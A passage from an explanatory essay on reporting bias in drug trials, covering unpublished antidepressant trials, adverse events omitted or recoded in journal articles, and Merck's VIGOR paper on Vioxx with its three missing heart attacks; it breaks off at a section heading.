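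Turner and colleagues measured the benefit as the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data for all 74 trials and 0.41 in the journal articles, or 32% higher. The articles exaggerated the benefit of each of the 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

Most of the increase came from the missing trials. In the FDA's data, the average effect was 0.37 in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones. The published trials had about 73% of the patients, so weighting by patients gives an overall average of 0.73 × 0.37 + 0.27 × 0.15 = 0.31. (The actual calculation uses more complicated weights but gives the same answer.) Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raises the average from 0.31 to 0.37, even if the published results match the FDA's data.

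Chance helps explain why selective publication makes drugs look so much better. Suppose a drug has a true effect of 0.31, and its maker runs many trials with 75 patients on the drug and 75 on placebo, roughly the median size here. The results will scatter around 0.31, and slightly fewer than half will reach the effect of about 0.32 needed for statistical significance. The FDA's 51% is therefore about what honestly run trials of a modestly effective drug should produce, and the trials that failed were not necessarily bad ones. But if journals print only the successes, the average published effect will be about 0.45, because only trials that happened to overestimate the drug's effect will be published.

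The rest of the increase, from 0.37 to 0.41, arose within the published trials, where the articles gave different results from the FDA reviews for the same studies. Turner and colleagues usually had to work out the effect *g* from a trial's *P* value and the number of patients in each group:

*g* = *t* × √(1/*n*<sub>drug</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>placebo</sub>)

Here *t* is the test statistic that corresponds to the *P* value. In a trial with 75 patients per group, a primary outcome with *P* = 0.20 implies an effect of 0.21. If the article features a different rating scale with *P* = 0.04, the calculated effect rises to 0.34. Trials usually measure many outcomes, so an author disappointed by the primary result often has another scale to choose from.

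When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data for each drug, all 12 still beat placebo, but by a smaller margin than in the journal articles.

Under a 2004 lawsuit settlement, paroxetine's manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had to post the results of all its trials online, including those it ran after the drug's approval. In *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) used these postings to examine 12 trials in anxiety disorders. The average effect was 0.32 in the eight published trials, 0.17 in the four unpublished ones and 0.27 across all 12, so leaving out the unpublished trials inflated the apparent benefit by a little under a fifth.

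Publication bias may be worse for antidepressants than for some other psychiatric drugs. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* (Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley, 2012) applied the FDA comparison to drugs for schizophrenia. According to a 2022 update of the antidepressant study, also called *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, trials of schizophrenia and anxiety drugs show the same bias, but to a lesser extent.

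### Most adverse events never reach the article

*Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 evaluations that compared published and unpublished information on harms. The most useful evaluations compared the published and unpublished versions of the same trial. In the median comparison, 46% of the published versions contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished versions.

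Eleven evaluations compared the number of adverse events in the published and unpublished versions, and all found more in the unpublished one. A reader who relied on the articles would have missed between 43% and 100% of the events, with a median of 64%. For serious adverse events, the share missed ranged from 2% to 100%.

The evaluations also included 24 comparisons of particular kinds of event, such as deaths, suicides or breathing problems. The unpublished version reported more events in 18 of them and the same number in three. The article reported more in the remaining three, all from one evaluation. Golder and colleagues note that many of the evaluators couldn't explain the discrepancies.

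### Whether the missing events change the comparison with placebo

A journal article that leaves out the same share of events from both groups can hide a harm without biasing the relative risk, which is how many times more often the harm occurs on the drug than on placebo. In the invented diabetes trial, 20 of 1,000 patients on the drug and 8 of 1,000 on placebo had serious heart problems, a relative risk of 2.5. If the article left out half of the cases in each group, it would report 10 against 4, and the relative risk would still be 2.5. But the 95% confidence interval would widen from 1.11–5.65 to 0.79–7.94. Because the wider interval includes 1, the article could truthfully report no significant difference.

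Favorable and unfavorable data on harms often seem to have gone unpublished to roughly the same extent. Golder and colleagues found 20 pooled analyses of harms that had been run both with and without the unpublished data. Adding the data narrowed the confidence interval in 15 of them but seldom changed the conclusion. In three analyses an increase in risk became statistically significant, and in one a significant increase was no longer significant. Golder and colleagues warn against taking comfort from such a small sample of the thousands of pooled analyses of harms. They also cite cases, such as the flu drug Tamiflu, where reviewers reached a very different conclusion once they had the unpublished data.

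*Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone*, an analysis of 35 studies of the two antipsychotics, also found many events missing from the journal articles, which contained 82 serious adverse events compared with 650 in the clinical study reports. The relative risks were again similar, with no significant difference between the two sources, but with only 82 events in the articles, a moderate difference would have been hard to detect.

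Journal articles report some kinds of harm more fully than others. Researchers compared FDA reviews of 133 antidepressant trials with the matching articles. In both sources, patients on the drug had 2.4 times the odds of dropping out because of adverse events as patients on placebo. Dropouts are easy to count, and authors have to account for them to describe the trial. But 61 of the 97 articles didn't mention serious adverse events. Where the researchers could compare the two sources, the discrepancies often made the drug look better against placebo.

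Articles can also omit harms unevenly between groups, even when they omit only a few. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* compared articles with ClinicalTrials.gov entries for eight studies. The entries listed 13 serious adverse events and the articles listed nine. All four missing events happened to people in the MDMA groups: a cancer that had spread to the nervous system, a broken collarbone, a fainting episode and a case of suicidal behaviour. The drug surely didn't cause the cancer, but a psychiatrist would want to know about the suicidal behaviour.

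### How seven articles filtered the harms of orlistat

Orlistat is a slimming pill that reduces the absorption of fat from the gut. Its maker, Roche, submitted seven placebo-controlled trials to European regulators in the 1990s. *Assessment of Adverse Events in Protocols, Clinical Study Reports, and Published Papers* (2016), by Schroll, Penninga and Gøtzsche, compares the trials' study reports with their protocols and published articles. The researchers obtained the study reports under freedom of information rules. They had 8,716 pages on 4,225 patients.

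Six of the seven articles stated that "all adverse events were recorded", but all seven restricted which events they reported. Only four gave enough information for a count, which is shown here for the standard dose.

| Trial | What the article reported | Orlistat events published | Placebo events published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Events more common than 3%, unless the investigator judged them unrelated to the drug | 220 of 661 (33%) | 112 of 534 (21%) |
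| 2 | Events more common than 5%, with the same exception | 483 of 1,511 (32%) | 162 of 1,086 (15%) |
| 3 | "Common" events | 208 of 1,280 (16%) | 38 of 1,087 (3%) |
| 4 | Gut problems possibly or probably due to the drug and twice as frequent as on placebo | 240 of 1,737 (14%) | 35 of 1,327 (3%) |

The articles left out a larger share of the placebo events than of the orlistat events. In the fourth trial, where the two groups were the same size, the study report had 1.3 times as many events on orlistat as on placebo, while the published events suggest nearly seven times as many. The filter made orlistat's gut problems look worse, so the company is unlikely to have chosen it to hide the drug's best-known side effects.

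Such filters remove unexpected harms. An investigator is likely to judge an unfamiliar problem unrelated to the drug, and a rare one will never pass a 3% threshold. The FDA later warned of severe liver injury with orlistat, based on 13 cases of liver failure. Nothing suggests that such a case occurred in the trials, but if one had, these rules would have kept it out of the article.

The protocols didn't mention the filters and contained about four lines each on how to analyse harms, so the researchers think someone probably added the filters after the trials. Some of the coding rules had changed as well. In two trials, the study report counted certain gut problems only if the patient called them "bothersome", a condition missing from the protocol. Investigators on six trials had written "diarrhoea", and in every case the sponsor changed it to "liquid stools".

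For one trial, in patients with type 2 diabetes, Schroll, Penninga and Gøtzsche also checked the study report against its own appendix, which listed every event for every patient. They counted 3,446 events, whereas the report's summary had 2,128 because it counted each kind of event only once per patient. That is a reasonable way to find out how many people a drug affects, but the report didn't explain the method, which also concealed how long events lasted. Patients on orlistat had an average of 288 days of adverse events, against 141 on placebo, with overlapping events counted separately. Neither the report nor the article mentioned this, although the company had recorded how long each event lasted.

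The same trial shows how a definition can reverse a safety comparison. Twenty-three patients on placebo withdrew because of adverse events, compared with 12 on orlistat, so the placebo seemed harder to tolerate. Fourteen of the 23 left because their blood sugar was too high. Orlistat helps lower blood sugar, so the trial recorded a benefit of the drug as a harm of the placebo.

All this concerns one drug from the 1990s, when journals had little room for long tables. The study reports ran to between 71 and 270 pages for every page of article, so journals could not have printed them in full. *Reporting of harms outcomes*, a separate comparison of five orlistat trials, gives some support to the innocent explanation. Four of the five articles included 11% or fewer of the terms for serious adverse events, but the events found only in the study reports were mild and unrelated to the treatment.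 This is limited reassurance, because "unrelated" is a judgement made during the trial, often by people working for the sponsor.

### Deaths and suicides missing from articles on psychiatric drugs

Lack of space is a weaker excuse for leaving out a death. *Duty to Warn*, an article defending the FDA's warning about antidepressants and suicidal behaviour, describes a comparison of 142 trials of six psychiatric drugs. The researchers compared each trial's first full journal article with the summary that the manufacturer posted on a registry run by the industry's American trade association. The summaries recorded 151 deaths among patients taking the drugs. The articles left out 94 of those deaths (62%), eight of the 15 suicides, and 694 of the 1,608 serious adverse events (43%).

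The companies had chosen to make the fuller version public, and anyone could read it until the registry went offline in 2011. That makes deliberate concealment a less likely explanation for many of the gaps, but the registry didn't help doctors who read only the journal.

The number of serious events differed in 70 of the 142 pairs, and the researchers tried to explain why. In 18 pairs, the article covered a shorter period than the summary. One trial of the antipsychotic ziprasidone ran for 60 weeks and had eight serious events, but its article covered only the first eight weeks, when there were none. In another 18 pairs, the article used stricter criteria, such as counting only events that someone had attributed to the drug. In 24, the article left out information, and in ten it was more complete than the summary.

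So about half of the discrepancies had a defensible explanation. Publishing a separate article on the first eight weeks is normal practice, but readers may never see the later results, even though many patients take these drugs for years. The comparison's one serious gap is that it counted events only in patients who took the drugs, so it can't show whether the articles also left out deaths among patients on placebo, or whether the missing deaths would have changed anyone's view of the risk.

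### Suicide attempts under other names in the study reports

Clinical study reports are the company's own documents, so they aren't neutral records either. *Misrepresenting harms in antidepressant trials*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, points out that the guidelines on their contents are not mandatory and that their level of detail varies.

Sharma, Guski and colleagues (2016), in *Suicidality and aggression during antidepressant treatment*, read 64,381 pages of study reports on 70 trials of five antidepressants in 18,526 patients. They compared the coded terms in each report's tables with the patient-by-patient listings and the narratives, which describe in a few sentences what happened to a patient.

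The researchers counted 62 suicide attempts during the randomised phase of the trials. The tables had coded 27 of them as "emotional lability" or worsening depression, although the narratives or listings clearly described suicide attempts. One table listed an intentional overdose as "elevated liver enzymes". About half of the 63 episodes of suicidal thoughts also appeared under vaguer terms. Some suicidal thoughts were wrongly listed as suicide attempts. Vague coding can affect the drug and placebo groups equally, but a search of the tables for suicide attempts would have missed nearly half of them.

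The handling of deaths was more one-sided. Sharma and colleagues found that the companies had misreported four deaths, each time in the drug's favour. One patient on venlafaxine attempted suicide on day 21 of a 56-day trial and died in hospital five days later. The company classified the death as post-study because the patient had stopped treatment as a result of the attempt. In another trial, a patient on placebo died 26 days after the randomised phase ended, but the company did not classify that death as post-study.

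Even these reports were far more complete than the summaries on Eli Lilly's website. Sharma and colleagues compared the reports and summaries for the company's two drugs. The summaries mentioned all eight deaths after randomisation, but only two of the 20 suicide attempts and none of the 14 episodes of suicidal thoughts.

The pooled trials showed no clear increase in suicidal behaviour and thoughts among adults, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (0.51 to 1.28). Among children and adolescents, the odds ratio was 2.39 (1.31 to 4.33) for suicidal behaviour and thoughts and 2.79 (1.62 to 4.81) for aggressive behaviour. For events this rare, an odds ratio is close to a relative risk, so the risk of each harm more than doubled in this group. The suicidality finding agrees with earlier analyses. The aggression finding was new and is less secure, because only 11 of the trials were in young people and two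 of those included a clinic with suspect data. Without those two trials, the odds ratio for aggression fell to 2.19 (1.17 to 4.11).

A letter to the BMJ, *Re: Suicidality and aggression during antidepressant treatment*, called Sharma and colleagues' paper "fundamentally flawed in presentation and logic" and accused the journal of misrepresenting the results further in its press release. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to have measured the risks precisely. They had individual listings for only 32 of the 70 trials and no case report forms, and at least 44 trials had excluded patients at risk of suicide. They think their counts are probably too low. They cite an earlier reanalysis of Study 329, which found that a study report can also leave out events that are in the patients' records.

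### Which trials outsiders get to check

Researchers can compare journal articles with trial reports only when they can obtain the reports, and those trials are not a random sample. Turner and colleagues could study only drugs that the FDA had approved. The paroxetine data became public because of a lawsuit. Sharma and colleagues asked two regulators for reports on all the newer antidepressants but received only some. Researchers are also more likely to ask for files when they already suspect a problem, and a comparison that finds a large gap is easier to publish than one that finds none.

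*Reporting bias in medical research* found examples of reporting bias in 40 medical conditions and around 50 treatments, so the problem isn't confined to psychiatry. But these examples cannot show how common the problem is.

Registries allow a fairer sample than trials picked because of a scandal. *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Tang, Ravaud and colleagues, 2015) began with 300 trials drawn at random from those that had posted at least one serious adverse event. According to Golder and colleagues, it too found more events on the registry than in the articles. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared 202 trials with both posted and published results. The registry entries gave complete figures for serious adverse events in 99% of the trials, against 63% for the articles. The gap was much smaller for efficacy, at 79%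 against 69%. These samples still leave out trials whose sponsors posted nothing, but they show the same weakness in the reporting of harms.

### Trials with no company behind them

Academics leave out harms too. Most of the articles that Phillips and colleagues examined omitted some adverse events, although many of the trials had no industry funding. A review of mental health trials found that only about a fifth of its 103 drug trials reported clinical adverse events adequately. *Letter to the editor regarding 'Is combined antidepressant medication (ADM) and psychotherapy'* notes that psychotherapy trials, which involve no manufacturer, also fail to report adverse events thoroughly.

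A harm missing from an article is weak evidence of a commercial motive. Authors want readable articles, editors want short ones, and most researchers care more about whether a treatment works than about minor side effects such as headaches. Comparisons of study reports with articles don't show whether companies leave out more than academics do, because they mostly cover company trials. A university that isn't seeking approval for a drug has little reason to write a clinical study report, so outsiders often have nothing to compare its article with, which may be part of the reason company trials look worse.

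The antidepressant results are harder to explain by lack of space, which affects successful and unsuccessful trials alike. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive, but published only three of the other 36 without presenting them as successes. This pattern could arise only if the result affected whether a trial was published or how the article was written. For harms, the best evidence shows that articles omit a great deal, but only scattered cases show that the omissions favour the drug.

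## The heart attacks missing from the VIGOR paper on Vioxx

Comparisons of journal articles with trial reports show that the articles omit harms, but they seldom show who left them out or what those people knew. The painkiller Vioxx is one of the few cases where outsiders can find out. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The lawsuits that followed made public the company's internal emails and memos, which ran to some 20 million pages according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* (2008). Much of the argument over Vioxx has been about three heart attacks in a single trial.

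### Why Merck developed Vioxx

Vioxx is the brand name of rofecoxib, which the FDA approved in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual pain. Merck meant it to replace older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen, which can cause ulcers and bleeding in the stomach. By one estimate from the time, the older drugs caused more than 100,000 hospital admissions and 16,500 deaths a year in the United States. More than 80 million people took Vioxx before its withdrawal, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

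The older drugs block an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, which has two main forms. COX-2 appears where tissue is inflamed and helps cause pain and swelling. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and helps platelets, the blood cells that begin a clot, stick together. Merck's briefing for an FDA panel, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), explains the idea behind rofecoxib, which was that blocking only COX-2 should relieve pain as well as the older drugs did and be gentler on the stomach.

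That selectivity was also the reason to worry about the heart. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes clotting, while blood vessels produce prostacyclin, which discourages clotting and widens the vessels. Aspirin protects the heart by blocking thromboxane. A drug that lowers prostacyclin but not thromboxane could make clots more likely, as Mukherjee (2001) explained in a review of the new drugs.

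Merck had evidence for part of this mechanism before the drug went on sale. In 1997 Garret FitzGerald of the University of Pennsylvania found in a Merck-funded study that Vioxx interfered with prostacyclin. Prospect reports that FitzGerald had to resist requests to tone down the conclusion. Merck followed up the finding without FitzGerald's help. The trials it submitted for approval covered about 5,000 patients in total, but Merck had not designed any of them to measure the risk of heart attacks.

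### What VIGOR tested

Merck ran the Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research trial, known as VIGOR, to prove that the drug was safer for the stomach than naproxen. It hoped to persuade the FDA to drop the stomach warning from the Vioxx label. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000. Two of its 13 authors worked for Merck.

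The trial randomised 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis at 301 centres in 22 countries. Of these, 4,047 took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use. The other 4,029 took a standard dose of naproxen, 500 mg twice a day. The trial had no placebo group. The median follow-up was nine months.

The primary outcome was a confirmed symptomatic ulcer, bleed, perforation or obstruction in the upper gut. Patients on rofecoxib had 56 of these events and patients on naproxen had 121, or 2.1 and 4.5 per 100 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year). The relative risk was 0.5 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6). The rofecoxib group also had less than half as many of the most dangerous events, 16 compared with 37, and the two drugs relieved arthritis equally well. FDA reviewers agreed that Merck had demonstrated the stomach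 benefit.

The trial was less well suited to measuring harm to the heart. It excluded people who had had a heart attack or bypass operation in the previous year, and people whose doctors thought they needed aspirin. Independent, blinded committees reviewed possible heart problems and strokes, but only for a future analysis of several trials combined. The study design did not specify a separate analysis for VIGOR.

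According to the article, the committees were reviewing such events because older painkillers inhibit platelets, so patients on naproxen might have fewer clots than patients on rofecoxib. This explanation included the possibility that naproxen might protect the heart, but did not mention that rofecoxib might damage it.

### Two dates for the end of counting

The article counted heart attacks only up to 10 February 2000 but counted stomach events for about another month. In those extra weeks, three more patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, and none on naproxen did. The article's methods section didn't mention that the cutoff dates differed.

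Five years later the journal's editors recalculated the results with the three heart attacks included. They published the figures with and without them in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), a formal notice that the paper might be unreliable.

| Patients and count | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, as published | 17 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.39 to 17.37 |
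| All patients, with the three added | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.68 to 20.13 |
| No indication for aspirin, as published | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.63 to 10.02 |
| No indication for aspirin, with the three added | 12 | 4 | 3.00 | 0.91 to 12.78 |

The two groups had almost the same number of patient-years, so each relative risk is close to the ratio of their heart attack counts. For all patients, 20 heart attacks in 2,698 patient-years is 0.74 per 100, and 4 in 2,699 is 0.15 per 100.

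The three heart attacks hardly change the trial's result, which already showed a large difference between the groups. The editors' tables imply about 383 extra patient-years in each group in the weeks after the cut-off. Three heart attacks in that time is a rate of about 0.8 per 100 patient-years, close to the 0.73 among patients on rofecoxib before it. If heart attacks kept splitting 17 to 4 between rofecoxib and the other group, there would be about an even chance that the next three would all occur on rofecoxib.

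The missing heart attacks matter more for judging who was at risk. Doctors often give low-dose aspirin to people who have already had a heart attack, angina or a stroke. By the FDA's criteria, 4% of the patients in VIGOR should have been taking it but weren't. This small group had 38% of the heart attacks reported in the article (8 of 21, all on Vioxx). Among the other 96% of patients, the article reported no significant difference in heart attacks between the drugs. A doctor could easily conclude that Vioxx was safe for anyone without known heart disease.

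All three missing heart attacks were in that 96%. Adding them brings the group's count to 12 on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. Curfman told HealthDay (*New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*) that this changed the conclusion that only high-risk people were in danger.

The difference among these patients was still not significant, because the new interval just includes 1. In an exact test on the counts, the *P* value falls from about 0.27 to about 0.08. But even the published numbers didn't support the reassuring conclusion. With 9 heart attacks against 4, the true risk could have been anything from a third lower to ten times higher. A significant difference in one group of patients but not in another doesn't show that the drug affects the two groups differently.

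### How the article described the difference

For stomach events, the VIGOR paper divided the rate on rofecoxib by the rate on naproxen, which is the usual way to report the effect of a new drug. For heart attacks, it did the reverse and reported that they were less common on naproxen (0.1% against 0.4%), with a relative risk of 0.2 (0.1 to 0.7). These figures are the rounded reciprocals of 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37), the relative risk on rofecoxib compared with naproxen.

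Berman, in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, finds no reasonable explanation for the switch and thinks it disguised a nearly fivefold difference. The switch would have seemed natural to authors who believed naproxen was protecting the heart. They didn't hide the result, since it was in the abstract. But they gave only percentages for heart attacks, while they gave tables of counts and a graph over time for stomach events.

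For every 1,000 patients who took rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year, about 24 fewer would have an upper gut event, including 8 fewer of the most dangerous kind, but about 6 more would have a heart attack. The VIGOR paper calculated that doctors would need to treat only 41 patients with rofecoxib to prevent one gut event. The same calculation for heart attacks, with all 20 included, gives one additional heart attack for about every 170 patients treated for a year.

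### Could naproxen have prevented 80% of heart attacks?

Bombardier and colleagues suggested that naproxen protects the heart in the way aspirin does. This is biologically plausible because naproxen blocks COX-1, which makes platelets less sticky. If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, a relative risk of 0.2 would mean that naproxen had prevented 80% of the heart attacks its users would otherwise have had. VIGOR couldn't test this explanation because, as the review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* points out, the trial had no placebo group to show which drug had changed the risk.

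Aspirin is the standard drug for preventing heart attacks, and large trials have generally found that it prevents between about a fifth and just under half of them. Naproxen would have to be far more effective than aspirin to prevent 80%.

That comparison is a little unfair to Merck, because 80% is only the central estimate and VIGOR recorded few heart attacks. The confidence interval shows how small naproxen's benefit could have been if rofecoxib were harmless. With the published 17 heart attacks, the lower end of the interval is 1.39, so naproxen would have had to prevent at least 28% of heart attacks (1 − 1/1.39), which is well within aspirin's range. With all 20, the lower end is 1.68 and the minimum rises to 40%, near the top of that range. The omission therefore made Merck's explanation look more plausible than the full data did.

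The direct evidence on naproxen was weak. Shari Targum, an FDA medical officer who reviewed the heart data in February 2001, noted that no prospective placebo-controlled trial supported the theory. Researchers later pooled 11 observational studies and estimated a relative risk of 0.86 with naproxen, a reduction of only 14%. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events in the Randomized, Controlled Alzheimer's Disease Anti-Inflammatory Prevention Trial* gives reasons to doubt even that, several of them from testimony by the FDA safety researcher David Graham. None of the three studies that followed groups of users over time found a significant benefit. Of the three studies with the largest apparent benefit, one mostly compared naproxen with ibuprofen, and another found the same benefit in people who had stopped taking naproxen as in current users. Some more recent studies found a moderately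 higher risk with naproxen. All of these studies are open to bias because doctors and patients chose the drug.

If naproxen prevents 14% of heart attacks, the fivefold difference in VIGOR would still imply that rofecoxib multiplied the risk by about 4.3, and the lower end of the interval would be about 1.4. Naproxen could have contributed to the difference but is very unlikely to account for all of it.

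Berman also argues that naproxen can't have been protective because heart problems in that group kept rising during the trial. This argument fails because the graph of these problems shows a running total, which can only go up. Merck had a better argument, which was that its other trials had shown no clear difference between rofecoxib and either placebo or painkillers other than naproxen.

The cause of the difference hardly mattered to a patient choosing between the two drugs. Targum wrote that naproxen would be the preferred drug for heart safety whether it protected the heart or rofecoxib damaged it.

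### Who chose the cut-off date

Merck defended the article the same day the editors published their notice. In a statement reported in MM+M's *NEJM*, the company said the three heart attacks had occurred after a "pre-specified" cut-off date and did not materially change the article's conclusions, and that it had given the data to the FDA in 2000.

Thomas Schnitzer, one of the authors from outside Merck, gave a fuller defence in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said that the trial's data safety and monitoring board, an independent committee that watches for danger to patients while a trial is running, had decided that it needed to look at heart problems. The board set a date for that analysis and didn't tell the investigators. Schnitzer called it a cardinal rule of clinical research that nobody changes the stopping date afterwards. He also argued that four times the risk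 and five times the risk are essentially the same. (He recalled that the two dates were about two weeks apart. Prospect reports a month, which fits better with the March completion date in Merck's own briefing.)

The rule is sound because choosing the date after seeing the results would be selective reporting. But a date can be called "pre-specified" even if it was set after the trial began. This cut-off date can't have come from the original design, which included no separate analysis of heart problems. According to Schnitzer, the board chose it during the trial, and such boards can see results for each treatment group.

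Deborah Shapiro, Merck's statistician on the trial, who co-wrote the article, could see them too. She testified that she and the board were the only people who knew which patients were taking which drug. Kline & Specter, a law firm for the plaintiffs, published an extract from her evidence in *Deposition Testimony of Deborah Shapiro*. The firm probably didn't choose the extract neutrally, but it quotes her own words.

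None of this shows that anyone picked the date to exclude particular heart attacks. If the board fixed it before 10 February, the three patients were still well then. But someone who had seen the earlier results could have known that there were more heart attacks on rofecoxib and that an earlier date would probably mean fewer of them in the analysis.

According to the same testimony, Merck made another change during the trial. In December 1999 it shortened the list of events that it sent to the independent committees for review, removing congestive heart failure among others. Shapiro said that her colleagues did this because the removed terms had not been producing suitable cases, and that they did not know the results at the time. That may well be right, and the change does not affect the count of heart attacks, but the article did not mention it.

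### What the authors knew before publication

The cut-off date can explain why the main analysis left out the three heart attacks, but not why the article never mentioned them. Merck began to see the results by treatment group on 9 March 2000. That month Edward Scolnick, its head of research, wrote to colleagues that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there". A memo dated 5 July 2000 shows that at least two of the authors knew about the three extra heart attacks by then. According to Curfman and colleagues, they knew at least two weeks before submitting the first of two revisions and four and a half months before the journal published the article.

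The VIGOR paper could therefore have followed Schnitzer's rule and still informed doctors by keeping the planned analysis and adding a sentence about the three later heart attacks.

Schnitzer said the authors from outside Merck did not learn of the extra heart attacks until about six months after publication. He also suggested that they didn't need to know, because heart problems were not part of the predefined study. If he is right about the timing, 11 of the 13 authors signed a safety paper without the full count of heart attacks. In a company-run trial, academic authors may know only what the sponsor tells them.

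In a second accusation, the editors cited a computer diskette showing that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before the authors first submitted it in May 2000. Curfman told HealthDay that a Merck editor had removed data including the numbers of heart attacks and deaths. Schnitzer replied that the deleted table was empty. These accounts contradict each other, so the deletion is weaker evidence than the July memo.

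Merck's board paid $21 million for an investigation led by a former federal judge, John Martin. Pharmaceutical Executive's *'Merck Did Nothing Wrong,' Martin Report says* (2006) describes its finding that the researchers were wrong about what had caused the heart problems but never intended to conceal the risk. Critics called the report self-serving, but its finding could still be true. Researchers who sincerely believed that naproxen explained the difference in heart attacks would have seen little reason to mention three more, but leaving them out would still have misinformed doctors.

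In March 2006 the journal published a letter in which the authors outside Merck stood by the article, and the journal reaffirmed its concern. In written answers to Pharmaceutical Executive, the editors said that the article should have given stomach and heart problems roughly equal space, with tables and a graph for both. They also rejected the idea that authors need report only the harms they had planned to study, and wrote that an article must include any clinically relevant harm, even an unexpected one. The editors' position is stronger, because a rule that excused authors from reporting unplanned findings would let them leave out the unexpected harms that doctors most need to hear about.

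### What the FDA had published by 2001

The missing heart attacks became public within three months of the paper's publication. The FDA held a public meeting of its arthritis advisers on 8 February 2001 and put its reviews of the VIGOR data online. The reviews included all 20 heart attacks and showed that patients on rofecoxib had 2.37 times the risk of a cardiovascular event of any kind (1.39 to 4.06). The gap between the groups appeared after three or four months and widened faster after eight.

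The advisers agreed that Vioxx was easier on the stomach but were less sure about its effect on the heart. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist, asked whether the rate of heart problems was unusually low on naproxen or unusually high on Vioxx, and thought that naproxen was at least partly protective. The acting chair warned that the aspirin figures Nissen cited in support were weaker than the committee's other evidence. Berman accuses the panel of playing down the risk and notes that seven of the ten invited experts had interests in the companies under review. But Nissen soon did more than most to publicise the danger, as a co-author of Mukherjee's review that August. According to Prospect, the panel also concluded that doctors should be warned about the heart risk.

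Merck kept promoting the drug as safe for the heart. In May 2001 it issued a press release titled "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety Profile of Vioxx". On 17 September the FDA sent the company a warning letter, which Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Merck's Promotion Of Its Arthritis Drug Rofecoxib (VIOXX) Crosses Legal Lines* (2001) quotes. The agency called the press release's safety claim "simply incomprehensible", given the "four to five fold increase" in heart attacks in VIGOR. It also objected to what Merck's sales staff had told pharmacists at two conferences, and to a series of promotional telephone talks in which a doctor had minimised the heart attacks.

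California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about 'Misleading' Arthritis Drug Ads* reports that the FDA also criticised the naproxen explanation, pointing out that no adequate and well-controlled studies supported it. Merck was free to propose the theory, but it had been presenting it to doctors as settled.

The letter was the strongest step the FDA could readily take, because the agency had no power to fine a company for misleading advertising and rarely brought criminal charges. The label did not carry a caution about patients with heart disease until 2002. Merck eventually pleaded guilty to a different offence involving Vioxx. The Justice Department's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme Sentenced* explains that the company had promoted the drug for rheumatoid arthritis, the disease that VIGOR's patients had, before the FDA approved that use.

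### Why the journal acted only in 2005

The editors acknowledge that they first learned of the three heart attacks in 2001, from the FDA's data. They say they assumed the cases had come to light too late for the authors to include. They changed their minds when lawyers for Vioxx patients obtained the July 2000 memo by subpoena. Curfman saw evidence that the authors had known earlier when he testified in the litigation on 21 November 2005. The journal published its notice on 8 December, as a jury in one of the Vioxx cases was hearing closing arguments.

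The memo explains why the editors began to doubt the authors' honesty, but not why they had left the numbers uncorrected for more than four years. An article that reports 17 heart attacks when there were 20 needs a correction whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

MM+M's *NEJM sat on Vioxx article warnings for years* (2006), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that a pharmacist phoned a radio show in 2001 and told Jeffrey Drazen, editor-in-chief of the New England Journal of Medicine, about the missing heart attacks. She also sent the medical journal a letter, which it did not publish.

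In a newspaper report reposted by the law firm Beasley Allen, John Abramson of Harvard Medical School accused the journal of blaming Merck to divert attention from its own responsibility. Curfman replied that the editors had been "prudent". He later conceded that lax editing might have helped the authors make misleading claims. In 2000, the editors could have asked for the actual numbers of heart attacks, or questioned a relative risk that ran in the opposite direction from all the others.

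The journal also earned between $697,000 and $836,000 by selling 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck. There is no evidence that this income delayed the correction, but it gave the journal a financial interest in an article it was responsible for correcting.

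## What Merck's other Vioxx trials showed before the withdrawal

Merck could attribute the difference in heart attacks in VIGOR to naproxen because that trial had no placebo group. But when VIGOR ended in March 2000, Merck was already running two trials that compared rofecoxib with placebo. They tested whether the drug could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease in older people who took 25 mg a day, the highest dose recommended for long-term use. Naproxen could not explain a higher death rate on rofecoxib than on placebo in these trials.

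The *treatment trial*, Merck's protocol 091, gave rofecoxib or a placebo for a year to 692 people with possible or probable Alzheimer's disease. The *prevention trial*, protocol 078, enrolled 1,457 people over 65 with mild memory and thinking problems to see how many would develop the disease. Merck planned to run it for two years but extended it to four because fewer people than expected were developing Alzheimer's.

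Neither trial found a benefit. In the prevention trial, doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease at a rate about 46% higher in participants on rofecoxib than in those on placebo. In March 2001, Merck stopped a third trial, which had 758 patients and was similar to the treatment trial. It never published the details of that trial.

### Two counts of the same deaths

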